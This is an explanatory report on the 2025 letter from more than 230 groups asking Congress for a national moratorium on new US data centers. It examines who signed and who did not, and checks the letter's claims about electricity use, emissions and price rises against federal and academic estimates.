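# The call by more than 230 groups for a national moratorium on new US data centers

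## What did the letter ask for, and who signed it?

On December 8, 2025, more than 230 American organizations sent Congress a letter asking for a national moratorium on new data centers, the buildings full of computer servers that run websites, business software and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, wrote the letter and collected the signatures. Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth US are the best known of the other signers.

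Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025) is a short letter followed by several pages of signers' names. The signers ask for "a national moratorium on the approval and construction of new data centers" to last "until adequate regulations can be enacted" that fully protect communities, families, health and the environment. They call the building boom "one of the biggest environmental and social threats of our generation" and attribute it to cryptocurrency and generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images on request.

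### Data centers, megawatts and moratoria

A data center can be as small as a locked room in an office. Sierra Club's *Stop AI Data Centers*, a toolkit for local campaigners, defines data centers as ranging from in-house facilities that serve one organization to "hyperscale" sites that the major cloud companies operate. Whatever the data center's size, its servers need steady power and a way to remove heat, often using water.

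AI has raised the top of that range. Training a large AI model and then answering millions of users' requests takes many thousands of specialized chips, and companies now plan whole campuses around them. Developers measure a site's size by the maximum rate at which it can draw electricity, in megawatts (MW). Inside Climate News' *Environmental Groups Demand a Nationwide Freeze on Data Center Construction* opens with a photograph of a 75 MW site under construction in Denver. In late 2025, Michigan regulators approved a 1,400 MW project in Saline Township, in what the Michigan chapter of the Sierra Club (2026) called a rushed process. Sierra Club's *Data Centers* mentions a 3,200 MW site in Effingham County, Georgia, meant to serve the AI company OpenAI.

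The amount of electricity used, as opposed to the rate of use, is measured in kilowatt-hours on a household bill and in terawatt-hours (TWh) at national scale. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 95,000 average US homes use in a year. If both sites ran at their maximum all year, the Denver site would use roughly 0.66 TWh, as much as 62,000 homes, and the Georgia site would use 28 TWh, as much as 2.7 million homes. Actual use is lower, since few sites run at their maximum around the clock. Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), the press release accompanying the letter, puts electricity use by US AI data centers at up to 300 TWh a year by 2028.

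A moratorium is a temporary legal halt that, unlike a ban, ends on a set date or when some condition is met. Local governments have used moratoria on data centers mostly to give themselves time to write rules. According to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, by the law firm WilmerHale, many jurisdictions rescind them or let them lapse once they have permanent standards on matters such as noise, water use and the distance between a site and its neighbors.

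### The five claims

The signers give five reasons for a halt.

| Subject | Claim in the letter |
|---|---|
| Electricity | If data centers triple in the next five years, they will use as much electricity as about 30 million households. |
| Water | The same tripling would take as much water as 18.5 million households use, for cooling the servers alone. |
| Fossil fuels | Fossil fuels supply 56 percent of the electricity that data centers use. |
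| Electricity prices | Electricity rates rose 21.3 percent from 2021 to 2024, far faster than inflation, largely because of data centers. |
| Jobs | AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in five years and raise unemployment by up to 20 percent, according to an AI executive. |

The letter does not name the executive. FedScoop's *Environmental groups to Congress* identifies him as Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who made the prediction in an interview with the news site Axios.

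### What the signers left open

Anyone turning the letter into law would first have to settle several things, including how large a data center must be to be covered. The letter calls for a halt to "new data centers" and sets no size threshold, so read literally, it would cover a hospital's new server room as well as the Georgia campus. The signers probably didn't intend that. When Food & Water Watch first took up the demand in October 2025, it spoke of "large-scale" data centers, and in June 2026 it described a second letter with the same wording as a call to stop "hyperscale" ones.

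The letter also sets no end date for the moratorium and no deadline for Congress to write the rules. It is unclear, too, how the moratorium would treat projects already under way. A halt on approvals would still let a developer with permits build. A halt on construction might stop that developer, depending on whether a half-built campus counts as "new," and billions of dollars could depend on that definition.

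The largest gap concerns the rules that would end the halt. Mitch Jones, the group's managing director of policy and litigation, gave National Public Radio some examples the next day. Brady (2025) reported in *Environmental groups call for a moratorium on data center construction* that Jones suggested Congress could give more oversight to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales. Congress could also regulate the water that data centers use for cooling, or bring their construction under existing federal environmental laws. Jones did not say that these steps together would be enough.

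Other signers wanted state and local governments to write the rules. Bridge Rauch, an organizer with the Clean Air Coalition of Western New York, wanted a federal moratorium to give those governments time to do so, according to Food & Water Watch's *50+ New York Groups Call for Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). OK Energy Today's *Coalition demands nationwide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the coalition asked for standards on energy sourcing, cost allocation, water and siting, but the letter does not contain that list.

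It is also unclear whether the organizers think any rules could suffice. The word "until" implies that adequate regulation is possible. Jones was more guarded on the radio, speaking of finding out "if it's possible" to build data centers safely. In a later Food & Water Watch statement, *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the group's founder and executive director, Wenonah Hauter, said it was still undetermined "if – not how" the industry could operate with enough protection for people. On that view, the pause might never end, which would make it hard to distinguish from a ban.

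New York State's pause, which Governor Kathy Hochul ordered in July 2026, covers facilities that draw 50 MW or more and can last up to one year, according to *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026). The December letter had a different purpose from Hochul's order. The invitation to sign described it as "intended to draw a line, and show the breadth of opposition." Vague terms are easier for 230 organizations to agree on. The federal moratorium bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 had to be more specific than the letter.

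### Food & Water Watch and the autumn of 2025

Food & Water Watch campaigns on food safety, drinking water and climate. It previously spent years asking Congress for a national ban on fracking, the practice of injecting fluid into rock to release gas or oil. Jones told Brady that allies had introduced bills to do so "on multiple occasions," but none became law, and gas drilling is booming.

The demand for a data center moratorium took shape in under two months. On October 23, 2025, Food & Water Watch adopted a policy supporting a national halt, which it announced in *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025). The announcement describes the group as "likely the first national organization" to take that position publicly. By January, the group had dropped "likely" from the claim. Two weeks after the announcement, Food & Water Watch's *No More New Data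 Centers!* (2025) laid out most of the arguments that the letter compresses into its list: higher bills, fossil fuel expansion, pressure on drinking water, and job losses. The essay concedes that data centers are an important part of the internet, but it objects to the speed of AI-driven growth and the lack of rules, and asks for a pause until a regulatory framework exists.

The group then opened the letter for signatures through an online form, also titled *National Data Center Moratorium Now!*. Any nonprofit, faith institution, business, labor union, political club or student group could join if the person filling in the form confirmed they had the authority to sign.

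In an interview for *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025), Jones predicted that support for a moratorium would spread from the progressive wing of the Democratic Party "across the whole political spectrum." Jones also said the group hoped to broaden the conversation in Congress. Davidson considered a moratorium highly unlikely to become law under President Donald Trump.

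### The signers

The published list has 232 names, counting Food & Water Watch itself: 35 national organizations, 13 regional ones and 184 state and local groups from 35 states. The signers say they represent millions of people "in all 50 states," which presumably refers to the national organizations' members.

The state groups are unevenly spread. New York has 52, and California (13), Pennsylvania (12), New Jersey (11) and Massachusetts (10) bring the total for five states to more than half. Virginia has one, ARTivism Virginia, although northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. Texas has five. Environmental Defense Fund's *Texas tries to answer key questions about upcoming data center boom* (2026) counts 335 data centers operating there and 247 in development.

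So the signers' locations fit the convener's past campaigns better than they fit the locations of data centers, which they follow only loosely. Frack Action, Berks Gas Truth and Stop the Algonquin Pipeline Expansion all signed, as did many antinuclear groups, including Nuclear Watch South and the Ohio Nuclear Free Network. New York had also had an early version of the same dispute over cryptocurrency mines, data centers that earn bitcoin by running calculations nonstop. Yvonne Taylor, who fought the mines around the Finger Lakes, is vice president of Seneca Lake Guardian and president of the National Coalition Against Cryptomining, both of which signed. Only one December signer, No Data Center FLX, has "data center" in its name. But a name is weak evidence of what a group works on, and Jones told Davidson that the groups most willing to join were those with direct ties to communities fighting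 data centers.

Many news reports called the signers environmental groups, which is mostly right. But the list also includes:

- political organizations, such as Progressive Democrats of America, Our Revolution, the Green Party of Nassau County and the Democratic City Committee of Salem, Massachusetts;
- consumer and financial reform groups, such as Consumer Watchdog and Americans for Financial Reform;
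- religious bodies, such as First United Church of Tampa and Unitarian Universalists for a Just Economic Community;
- health professionals, chiefly Physicians for Social Responsibility;
- a hiking club on Long Island and an acupuncture business in Florida.

The political groups lean clearly to the left. No labor union appears, although the form invited unions to sign.

The 232 signatories are not all independent organizations, because chapters sign separately. Physicians for Social Responsibility appears six times, once for the national body and once each for San Francisco Bay, Maine, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Texas. This is not unusual for a sign-on letter, but it means the total reflects the reach of the convener's network and is a poor guide to how many people agree.

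News outlets also disagreed on the total. The convener's release and Milman's (2025) *More Than 200 Environmental Groups Demand Halt To New US Datacenters* both give "more than 230." Gizmodo's *250 Environmental Orgs Ask Congress for Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports more than 250, and eWeek's *Environmental Groups Demand AI Data Center Ban From US Congress* reports more than 350. The list sent to Congress supports the lowest figure, though it kept growing for a while. NYC-DSA Tech Action, the technology group of New York City's Democratic Socialists of America, is not on the December 8 list, but its *National Data Center Moratorium* announces that it signed and invites others to do the same. Late signatures might explain a count somewhat above 230, but they are less likely to explain 350.

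### Four large groups that did not sign

The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Environmental Defense Fund and Earthjustice, which are among the largest environmental organizations in the country, did not sign the letter. Davidson noted at the time that the signers were generally the most progressive green groups and did not include the more center-left ones. However, the absence of a group's signature does not mean that it opposes a pause.

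The Sierra Club's position is the most mixed. Its national organization wants data centers to "grow responsibly." It says they should pay for all the electricity they need, buy the vast majority of it from new renewable sources and storage, and disclose their power and water use, and that communities should stop projects that don't meet these conditions. In November 2026 the Sierra Club (2026) published a report warning that AI data centers could undo 15 years of climate progress unless guardrails came quickly. Some of its state chapters have gone further. In February 2026 the Michigan chapter called for a temporary moratorium on all data center development until legislators agreed on a statewide plan. Sierra Club's *WEALTH Coalition Demands Data Center Moratorium Pending Adoption of Guardrails* (2026) reports that the Kansas chapter worked with a coalition that made a similar demand in September.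 In New Jersey the club took no position on a moratorium. Sierra Club's *Legislation Can Protect Us From Data Centers* (2026) says the state needs rules quickly "whether or not we need a moratorium."

NRDC agrees with the signers that the industry is "under-regulated" but proposes a different remedy. Its *Responsible Data Center Development* (2026), a fact sheet for state and local officials, recommends that developers disclose their expected power demand, water use and pollution before a community consents to a project, and that data centers pay their fair share of infrastructure costs. It also advises governments to repeal tax incentives for poorly performing projects. Policy analyst McKenna Beck argues in NRDC's *A Better Path to Managing Data Center Load Growth* that, "done right," the technology industry can have the data centers it wants while customers' bills stay in check.

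The Environmental Defense Fund's tone is perhaps the furthest from the letter's. Natasha Vidangos, who leads its advocacy on technology policy, told Clynes in *AI and rising electricity costs* that AI would probably be "a mix of good and bad." She wants as much clean energy as possible, more flexible use of the grid, tight pollution standards for the fossil fuel plants that companies will build anyway, and rules that keep data center costs off household bills. A halt is not among the group's priorities. In Texas, it has submitted comments to the state's utility regulator.

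Earthjustice, which mainly litigates, takes the position closest to the signers'. When New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium bill in June 2026, Earthjustice applauded the vote and urged Governor Hochul to sign the bill in *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*. The following month it welcomed the governor's executive order. It has also fought a federal bill that would have exempted data centers from major environmental laws, as it recounts in *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*.

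It is unclear why these four groups stayed off the list. They do much of their data center work before state legislatures and utility commissions, where they bargain over terms, so they may not want their names on a demand for a total stop. Their statements do show that support for some kind of pause extends beyond the signers. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, also not on the list, asked in August 2026 for an 18-month halt on large data centers in five southeastern states, in *4 Reasons SACE Calls for 18-Month Moratorium* (2026).

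### From a letter to a campaign

The Guardian reported the letter exclusively on the day it went to Congress, and other outlets followed within the week. Some later accounts date the letter to January 2026. Rose Weinschenk of the Uptime Institute, which studies the data center industry, says it was signed that month. The confusion probably comes from renewed attention that winter. On January 22, 2026, Food & Water Watch launched a standing campaign with *Our New Campaign to Stop Data Centers!* (2026) and cited the 230 organizations as its base. The campaign supports local fights against particular projects and works for state laws that curb data center growth. In Washington, it tries to build support for a national halt and to block federal attempts to override state and local rules.

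A second letter to Congress followed on June 11, 2026, signed by more than 520 organizations according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The demand is word for word the same, and most of the claims are too. In its argument about prices, the new letter replaces the 21.3 percent figure with a 31 percent rise in average residential prices from 2020 to 2025, compared with 4 percent over the previous five years (Food & Water Watch, 2026). It also adds claims that data centers on Tribal lands strain the resources of Tribal governments and that generative AI misrepresents Tribal languages and history.

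The list of signers changed more than the letter's text. Indiana went from two groups to 19 and Virginia from one to five. Ten signers now had "data center" in their names, among them No Data Centers Hobart Indiana, Alaskans Against Data Centers and Edgecombe Neighbors for Data Center Accountability. Many of the new groups seem to have formed because of a particular project nearby, unlike the groups that had fought fracking and pipelines. A local of the American Federation of Government Employees also joined. The four large environmental groups still had not signed.

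The organizers launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition alongside the June letter. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) lists eight organizations on its coordinating committee, including the Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana and the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network. Neither letter names a bill, but Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes Food & Water Watch as a key backer of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal, and the group's online petition now asks members of Congress to pass it. *160+ Groups to Congress* (Gladstone, 2026) announced another joint letter on November 5, 2026, two days after the midterm elections. This narrower letter asks Congress to reject changes to federal permitting and to keep AI data centers off public lands.

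## How much electricity do data centers use, and how much do they add to emissions?

The letter's scenario, in which the number of data centers triples in five years, is plausible. It would take as much electricity as roughly 50 million households use, more than the letter's figure of 30 million.

### Where the 30 million came from

The number almost certainly comes from Food & Water Watch's *A No Brainer* (2025), a fact sheet published nine months before the letter. The letter's water figure, 18.5 million households, also appears there, in the line after the electricity figure. *A No Brainer* forecasts that energy demand from US data centers, including AI servers, could grow up to threefold between 2023 and 2028. It separately forecasts that AI alone could use around 300 TWh a year by 2028, enough for "over 28 million American households." An average US home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours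 a year, and dividing 300 billion kilowatt-hours by 10,500 gives about 28.6 million homes.

The organizers seem to have rounded 28 million up to 30 million in the letter and attached it to the wrong forecast, since the tripling referred to all data centers while the 300 TWh referred only to AI.

The group cites the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) for both forecasts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal laboratory, produced the report at the request of Congress. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, and would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. Berkeley Lab (2025) summarized this in its announcement as a load that would "double or triple by 2028." Tripling would bring the total to 528 TWh, about as much as 50 million average homes use in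 a year. The letter's 30 million homes would use about 316 TWh, slightly less than the bottom of the laboratory's range.

On the page that Food & Water Watch cites for its figure of 300 TWh for AI, Shehabi and colleagues estimate that all servers, including the conventional ones that run websites and office software, will use 240 to 380 TWh in 2028. Conventional servers used nearly 60 TWh in 2023. If they stayed at that level, AI servers would use about 180 to 320 TWh, which puts 300 near the top of the range. The wording in the press release that accompanied the letter, "up to 300" TWh, was therefore closer to the source than the fact sheet's "around 300."

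### What data centers use now

The laboratory's June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US electricity. It projects growth of 22 percent in 2025 and 29 percent in 2026, which would bring use to roughly 300 TWh this year. If that is right, data centers are already using about as much electricity as the letter warned they would in 2030.

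These figures are estimates, because operators disclose little about their energy use. The laboratory uses market analysts' shipment data and an assumed service life to estimate how many servers and AI chips are installed, then multiplies that number by the average power each one draws. It adds storage and networking equipment, and scales up the total to account for cooling and electrical losses. In 2024 the average site used 1.45 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reached its computing equipment.

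The same method shows that the growth is recent. Data center use stayed at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, as companies moved their computing from small server rooms to larger and more efficient sites. It reached 76 TWh in 2018 and had more than doubled from there by 2023. AI servers went from less than 2 TWh in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023, according to Shehabi and colleagues. Conventional servers also contributed to the growth, rising from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023.

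Neither total includes cryptocurrency mining, which the groups also blame for the boom. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, estimated that US cryptocurrency mining used about 70 TWh in 2023. Including it would raise that year's total to nearly 250 TWh.

### Why the projections spread so widely

Smith and colleagues' central projection is that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of US electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. They compare this with two other forecasts for 2030. In 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded research organization, gave a range of roughly 390 to 800 TWh. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected about 430 TWh.

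| Estimate | Year | TWh | Equivalent in average US homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter | about 2030 | 316 (implied) | 30 million |
| A tripling of 2023 use | no set year | 528 | 50 million |
| Shehabi and colleagues | 2028 | 325–580 | 31–55 million |
| Smith and colleagues | 2028 | 464 | 44 million |
| Smith and colleagues | 2030 | 649 (521–843) | 62 million (49–80 million) |
| EPRI | 2030 | 390–800 | 37–76 million |
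| IEA | 2030 | 430 | 41 million |

Every forecast in the table is higher than the letter's figure, but the tripling is fairly consistent with the laboratory's forecast. The laboratory's central case for 2030 is 2.8 times the level in 2025, the year of the letter, which was about 234 TWh. Its range is 2.2 to 3.6 times that level.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about future chip sales. Manufacturers have orders for the next six months to two years, and beyond that analysts are guessing. According to Smith and colleagues, recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 were as much as 50% lower than earlier ones, while forecasts of revenue from those chips rose, because the market had shifted toward fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. The IEA used a method similar to the laboratory's, but its estimate was about a third lower, mainly because it made different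 assumptions about shipments.

How hard the chips will work is also uncertain. Servers that answer users' requests need enough capacity for the busiest hours, so they sit idle much of the time. Smith and colleagues assume in their central case that these servers run at 20 percent of their computing capacity on average by 2030, and that an idle AI server draws 20 percent of its maximum power. Raising both assumptions to 30 percent increases the 2030 total to 782 TWh without adding any servers. Some industry experts told them that idle power could be as high as 50 percent of the maximum in commercial use, but a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer supported the 20 percent figure.

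Forecasts based on requests for grid connections can count the same data center more than once. A developer who has not settled on a site may ask several utilities to supply the same campus, and each utility may then include it in its forecast. Other requests are speculative and will never lead to a building. Shehabi and colleagues counted equipment partly because tracking projects that have not yet selected a power provider can overstate demand.

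Even real projects rarely draw all the power they request. Smith and colleagues put average use at around half of the connection's capacity, since operators want spare capacity for failures and maintenance. The totals in utility filings can therefore overstate how much electricity data centers will use. In June 2024, the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric received 26 applications for data centers that would together draw 3,500 MW, according to Food & Water Watch. Running at that level all year, they would use 31 TWh, about a sixth of what all US data centers used in 2024. If they ran at half that level and some projects dropped out, they would use less than half as much.

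The laboratory's projections warrant caution because an earlier one was wrong. In 2016 its researchers projected that data center electricity use would stay flat through 2020, but they did not foresee AI, and use rose. Their current scenarios leave out new regulation, shortages of grid power and technological breakthroughs, so they don't show how a moratorium or a lack of power would limit growth.

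If the national forecast that Smith and colleagues use is consistent with their own estimates, data centers will account for a third of the growth in US electricity use from 2024 to 2030, and the rest will come from other users, such as factories, electric vehicles and heating. The one-third share could be too low, because utilities may have expected more data centers than the laboratory did.

### What "56 percent" measures

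The letter's figure for fossil fuels matches one in *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, most of them at Harvard's school of public health, listed 2,132 data centers that operated between September 2023 and August 2024. They had the power capacity of 1,795 sites and estimated it for the other 337 with a statistical model, based mainly on building size. They calculated that the data centers used 193 TWh of electricity a year, assuming each ran at 75 percent of capacity.

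Power from different plants mixes on the grid, so nobody can trace it to a particular customer. Guidi and colleagues therefore assigned each data center to its balancing authority, the organization that keeps supply and demand equal in a region, and assumed that every power plant in the region served the data center in proportion to the plant's output. If a coal plant generated 10 percent of a region's electricity, they counted it as supplying 10 percent of the data center's. By this method, fossil fuels provided just over 56 percent of the data centers' electricity (coal alone provided 16 percent), renewables about 22 percent and nuclear power about 21 percent.

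The signers reported the finding correctly, but it describes the fuel mix of the regional grids, which is the same for any other electricity user on them. Fossil fuels generated about 60 percent of US electricity in 2023, so by this measure data centers depend on fossil fuels slightly less than the country as a whole. The figure is therefore weak evidence that data centers use unusually dirty power.

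### A carbon intensity that does not fit the fuel mix

Guidi and colleagues also report that data centers were responsible for 105.6 million metric tons of CO2-equivalent, a measure that expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. That would be about 2.2 percent of US emissions from energy use. They put the carbon intensity, or emissions per kilowatt-hour, at 548 grams, 48 percent above the national average of 369 grams. Both the emissions total and the carbon intensity look much too high, and the letter uses neither.

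It is hard to see how data centers could use a slightly cleaner mix of fuels than the country and still emit half again as much per kilowatt-hour. The sum is easy to check. The emission factors in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers in the United States*, work out to about 0.93 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour for coal and 0.40 for gas. With 16 percent of the electricity from coal and about 40 percent from gas, the average is:

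0.16 × 0.93 + 0.40 × 0.40 ≈ 0.31 kilograms, or 310 grams, per kilowatt-hour.

To reach 548 grams, the fossil fuel plants would have to average about 980 grams, more than a fleet that burned only coal.

The most likely explanation is that the intensity calculation left out nuclear and renewable plants, although the fuel mix included them. Dividing 310 grams by the fossil share of 56 percent gives about 550 grams, almost exactly the published number. California's figure also supports this explanation. Guidi and colleagues note that the state has almost no coal power and splits its supply between gas and cleaner sources, yet they give its main grid an intensity of 374 grams, close to that of gas plants alone. The study therefore counts California as dirtier than the national average. It counts the locations of about 95 percent of data centers as dirtier than average too, probably for the same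 reason. The equations in the paper's supplement include every plant, so the problem seems to be in the data or in how the researchers applied the formula.

Other sources support the lower figure. Shehabi and colleagues, who also used regional grid mixes, estimated that data centers emitted 61 million tons in 2023, or 340 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with a national average of 350. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Subregion Output Emission Rates (eGRID2023)* (2025), drawn from its database of power plants, gives the same national average. For the region that includes most of Georgia, the EPA's rate is about 383 grams, while Guidi and colleagues give 548. Applying 310 grams to Guidi and colleagues' 193 TWh gives about 60 million tons, or 1.2 percent of US energy emissions.

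*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, June 2026) covers 403 hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, that operated between May 2024 and April 2025. It estimates that they used 82 TWh of electricity (range 68 to 99) and caused 45 million tons of CO2 (range 37 to 54). Fossil fuels supplied 54 percent of the electricity. The paper reports a carbon intensity of 545 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, again 48 percent above the national average, but its shares of coal and gas imply about 295 grams. It attributes the high intensity to the concentration of hyperscale sites in regions with dirtier grids, but its fuel mix already reflects where the sites are. It also labels the rate for one large grid "combustion CI" (carbon intensity), which suggests that this rate covers only plants that burn fuel. At 295 grams, the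 central estimate of emissions would fall from 45 to about 24 million tons.

The newer study improves on the older one's treatment of electricity use. It tests four values for average use, from 48 to 70 percent of capacity, and takes 58 percent as its central case, whereas the older study assumed only 75 percent. According to the newer study, average use falls well short of the maximum because builders size a site's electrical equipment for the hottest days and for future expansion. At 58 percent, the 2,132 sites in the older study would have used about 149 TWh. The close match between the older study's 193 TWh and the laboratory's 192 TWh for 2024 may therefore be partly luck.

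### What the next data center adds

The marginal emission rate is more useful than the average for deciding whether to halt construction, because it measures how emissions change when demand rises. The average describes how clean the grid is today. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., defines marginal emissions on its *Emissions* web page as those "caused by producing the last megawatt of energy on the system." When a new data center switches on, nuclear plants, wind farms and solar farms are usually already producing all they can, so a gas or coal plant with spare capacity supplies the extra electricity.

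The EPA puts the national average emission rate for electricity at 775 pounds of CO2-equivalent per megawatt-hour, or about 352 grams per kilowatt-hour. The rate for "non-baseload" plants, which tend to adjust their output to demand, is 1,400 pounds, or about 635 grams. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid consider marginal rates the better measure of how growth in data center demand affects emissions.

In the supplement to their 2024 paper, Guidi and colleagues give a preliminary marginal estimate of 101 million tons for all the data centers they studied. This is close to their main total and is believable as a marginal figure. But it doesn't support the comparison with the national average, because that would compare a marginal rate with an average one.

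Marginal rates describe plants that already exist. Over several years, though, utilities respond to a large new load by building plants or keeping old ones open, so the emissions from growth depend on which plants they choose. If data centers' annual electricity use grows from about 300 TWh in 2026 to 649 TWh in 2030, the increase will be about 350 TWh. The table gives rough estimates of the emissions from that growth, compared with no growth.

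| Source of the additional electricity | Emissions per kWh | Added emissions in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| New wind, solar or nuclear power | near zero | near zero |
| 60 percent gas, 40 percent renewables | 240 g | 84 million tons |
| Today's average grid mix | 352 g | 123 million tons |
| Gas only | 400 g | 140 million tons |
| Today's non-baseload plants | 635 g | 222 million tons |
| Coal only | 930 g | 327 million tons |

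The second row uses a forecast that Food & Water Watch cites and calls "likely optimistic," in which renewables meet 40 percent of new data center demand by 2030. Meeting the new demand with gas alone would add about 3 percent to the roughly 4,800 million tons the United States emits each year from energy use, while meeting it with new clean power would add almost nothing. Policy on power plants could therefore matter about as much to the climate as the number of data centers. A moratorium would prevent fewer emissions than the table shows, because companies would keep installing chips in existing buildings and perhaps in those under construction. But the gas figures leave out methane leaks from wells and pipelines, and methane is a far stronger greenhouse gas than CO2. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid assume a leakage rate of 2.3 percent.

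### Clean-power contracts

Technology companies often report much lower emissions than these studies do, mainly because they take credit for the renewable energy they buy. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the world's largest corporate buyers. Under a power purchase agreement, a company commits to buying a wind or solar farm's output for years, and it can use that purchase to lower its reported emissions even if the farm is far from its data centers. Shehabi and colleagues, like both Guidi studies, ignore such contracts and base their emissions estimates only on the regional grid.

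Emissions estimates depend heavily on the accounting method. Food & Water Watch cites a Guardian analysis that found that, from 2020 to 2022, emissions from data centers owned by Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were more than seven times the official figures. Much of the gap reflects the difference between grid-based and contract-based accounting, and neither is right for every purpose, though the fact sheet calls the higher number the "real emissions." Grid-based accounting gives a company no credit for a wind farm that exists only because the company agreed to buy its power. Contract-based accounting can give full credit for a farm that would have operated anyway, or for solar power at noon that offsets a data center's use at midnight. In their hyperscale study, Guidi and colleagues would credit a contract only if someone could verify that generation and use matched in time.

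A company's purchase of clean power helps the climate only if it adds clean power that would not otherwise exist. Food & Water Watch likewise recommends renewable sources that do not take clean power away from other customers. Even by the companies' own accounts, the purchases have not kept up with growth. The fact sheet reports that Google's emissions rose nearly 50 percent from 2019 to 2023 and Microsoft's rose around 30 percent from 2020 to 2024.

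### Coal plants, gas plants and turbines

Individual utilities' decisions are the best evidence that data centers are increasing fossil fuel use. Food & Water Watch, drawing mostly on newspaper reports, lists cases in which power companies kept coal plants they had planned to close. In Georgia and Virginia, such plants will help meet data center demand. Near Milwaukee, where Microsoft is building a $3.3 billion data center, the local utility planned to keep coal units it had been due to retire and to expand gas power. In Salt Lake City, lawmakers and utility executives cut investment in renewables and extended the lives of coal plants. A coal plant that stays open emits more than twice as much CO2 per kilowatt-hour as a gas plant, so a few of these decisions can add more emissions than many solar contracts avoid.

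According to the fact sheet, utilities in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia plan to add 20,000 MW of gas plants by 2040, mainly because of data centers. If those plants ran 60 percent of the time, they would emit about 42 million tons of CO2 a year. In Louisiana, a utility planned its first new gas plants in 50 years to supply a Meta data center.

Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, chose these examples, and they don't show how much coal and gas power would have continued without data centers. Plans for 2040 may also change, and the group warns that gas development for AI could be a bubble that leaves utilities with plants nobody needs. Still, several of the cases link a particular plant to data center demand, which a national average cannot do. Data center demand can also bring back low-carbon power. In its fact sheet, the group counts the planned reopening of a reactor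 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to supply Microsoft as a harm, but the reactor would emit almost no CO2.

Some developers generate their own electricity instead of waiting for a grid connection. In Memphis, Elon Musk's AI company xAI was running at least 18 gas turbines without permits as of March 2025, according to Food & Water Watch, which cites the Southern Environmental Law Center. The surrounding neighborhoods are predominantly Black, and the group links pollution from such turbines to asthma and lung cancer. Studies based on grid electricity can miss this power, and Shehabi and colleagues state that on-site generation could significantly change their emissions estimate.

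Nearly every large data center also has diesel generators for emergencies. Without pollution controls, a diesel generator emits about 45 times as much nitrogen oxide per kilowatt-hour as gas-fired generation, according to emission factors in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog. The generators run mainly during tests and power cuts, so they add little to a site's annual CO2 emissions, but people living nearby breathe the exhaust.

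## Have data centers raised household electricity bills?

In most of the country, researchers have not found that data centers raised electricity prices. The clear exception is the territory of the grid operator PJM, where data centers have probably added about $10 a month to an average household's bill since June 2025. The letter's figure covers earlier years, when other causes mattered more.

### Where the 21.3 percent came from

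Food & Water Watch stated in the letter that electricity rates rose 21.3 percent from 2021 to 2024, but gave no source. The most likely source is the federal consumer price index for electricity, which tracks what households pay. It rose 14.3 percent in 2022, 3.3 percent in 2023 and 2.8 percent in 2024, which compounds to about 21.4 percent. Energy Information Administration data show a similar increase of just under 21 percent in the average residential price, from about 13.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2021 to about 16.5 cents in 2024. The letter's figure is therefore accurate for household prices.

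Overall consumer prices rose about 13 percent between December 2021 and December 2024, so electricity became roughly 7 percent more expensive relative to everything else. The signers were right that electricity prices rose faster than inflation, but "drastically" overstates the difference.

The comparison also depends on which customers are counted and which year it starts from. The average price for all customers, including shops and factories, rose about 17 percent from 2021 to 2024, while annual average consumer prices rose about 16 percent. Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, calculate that the all-customer price rose 23 percent from 2019 to 2024 and hardly changed after inflation. Starting in 2021 shows a larger real increase because that year came just before a sharp price jump.

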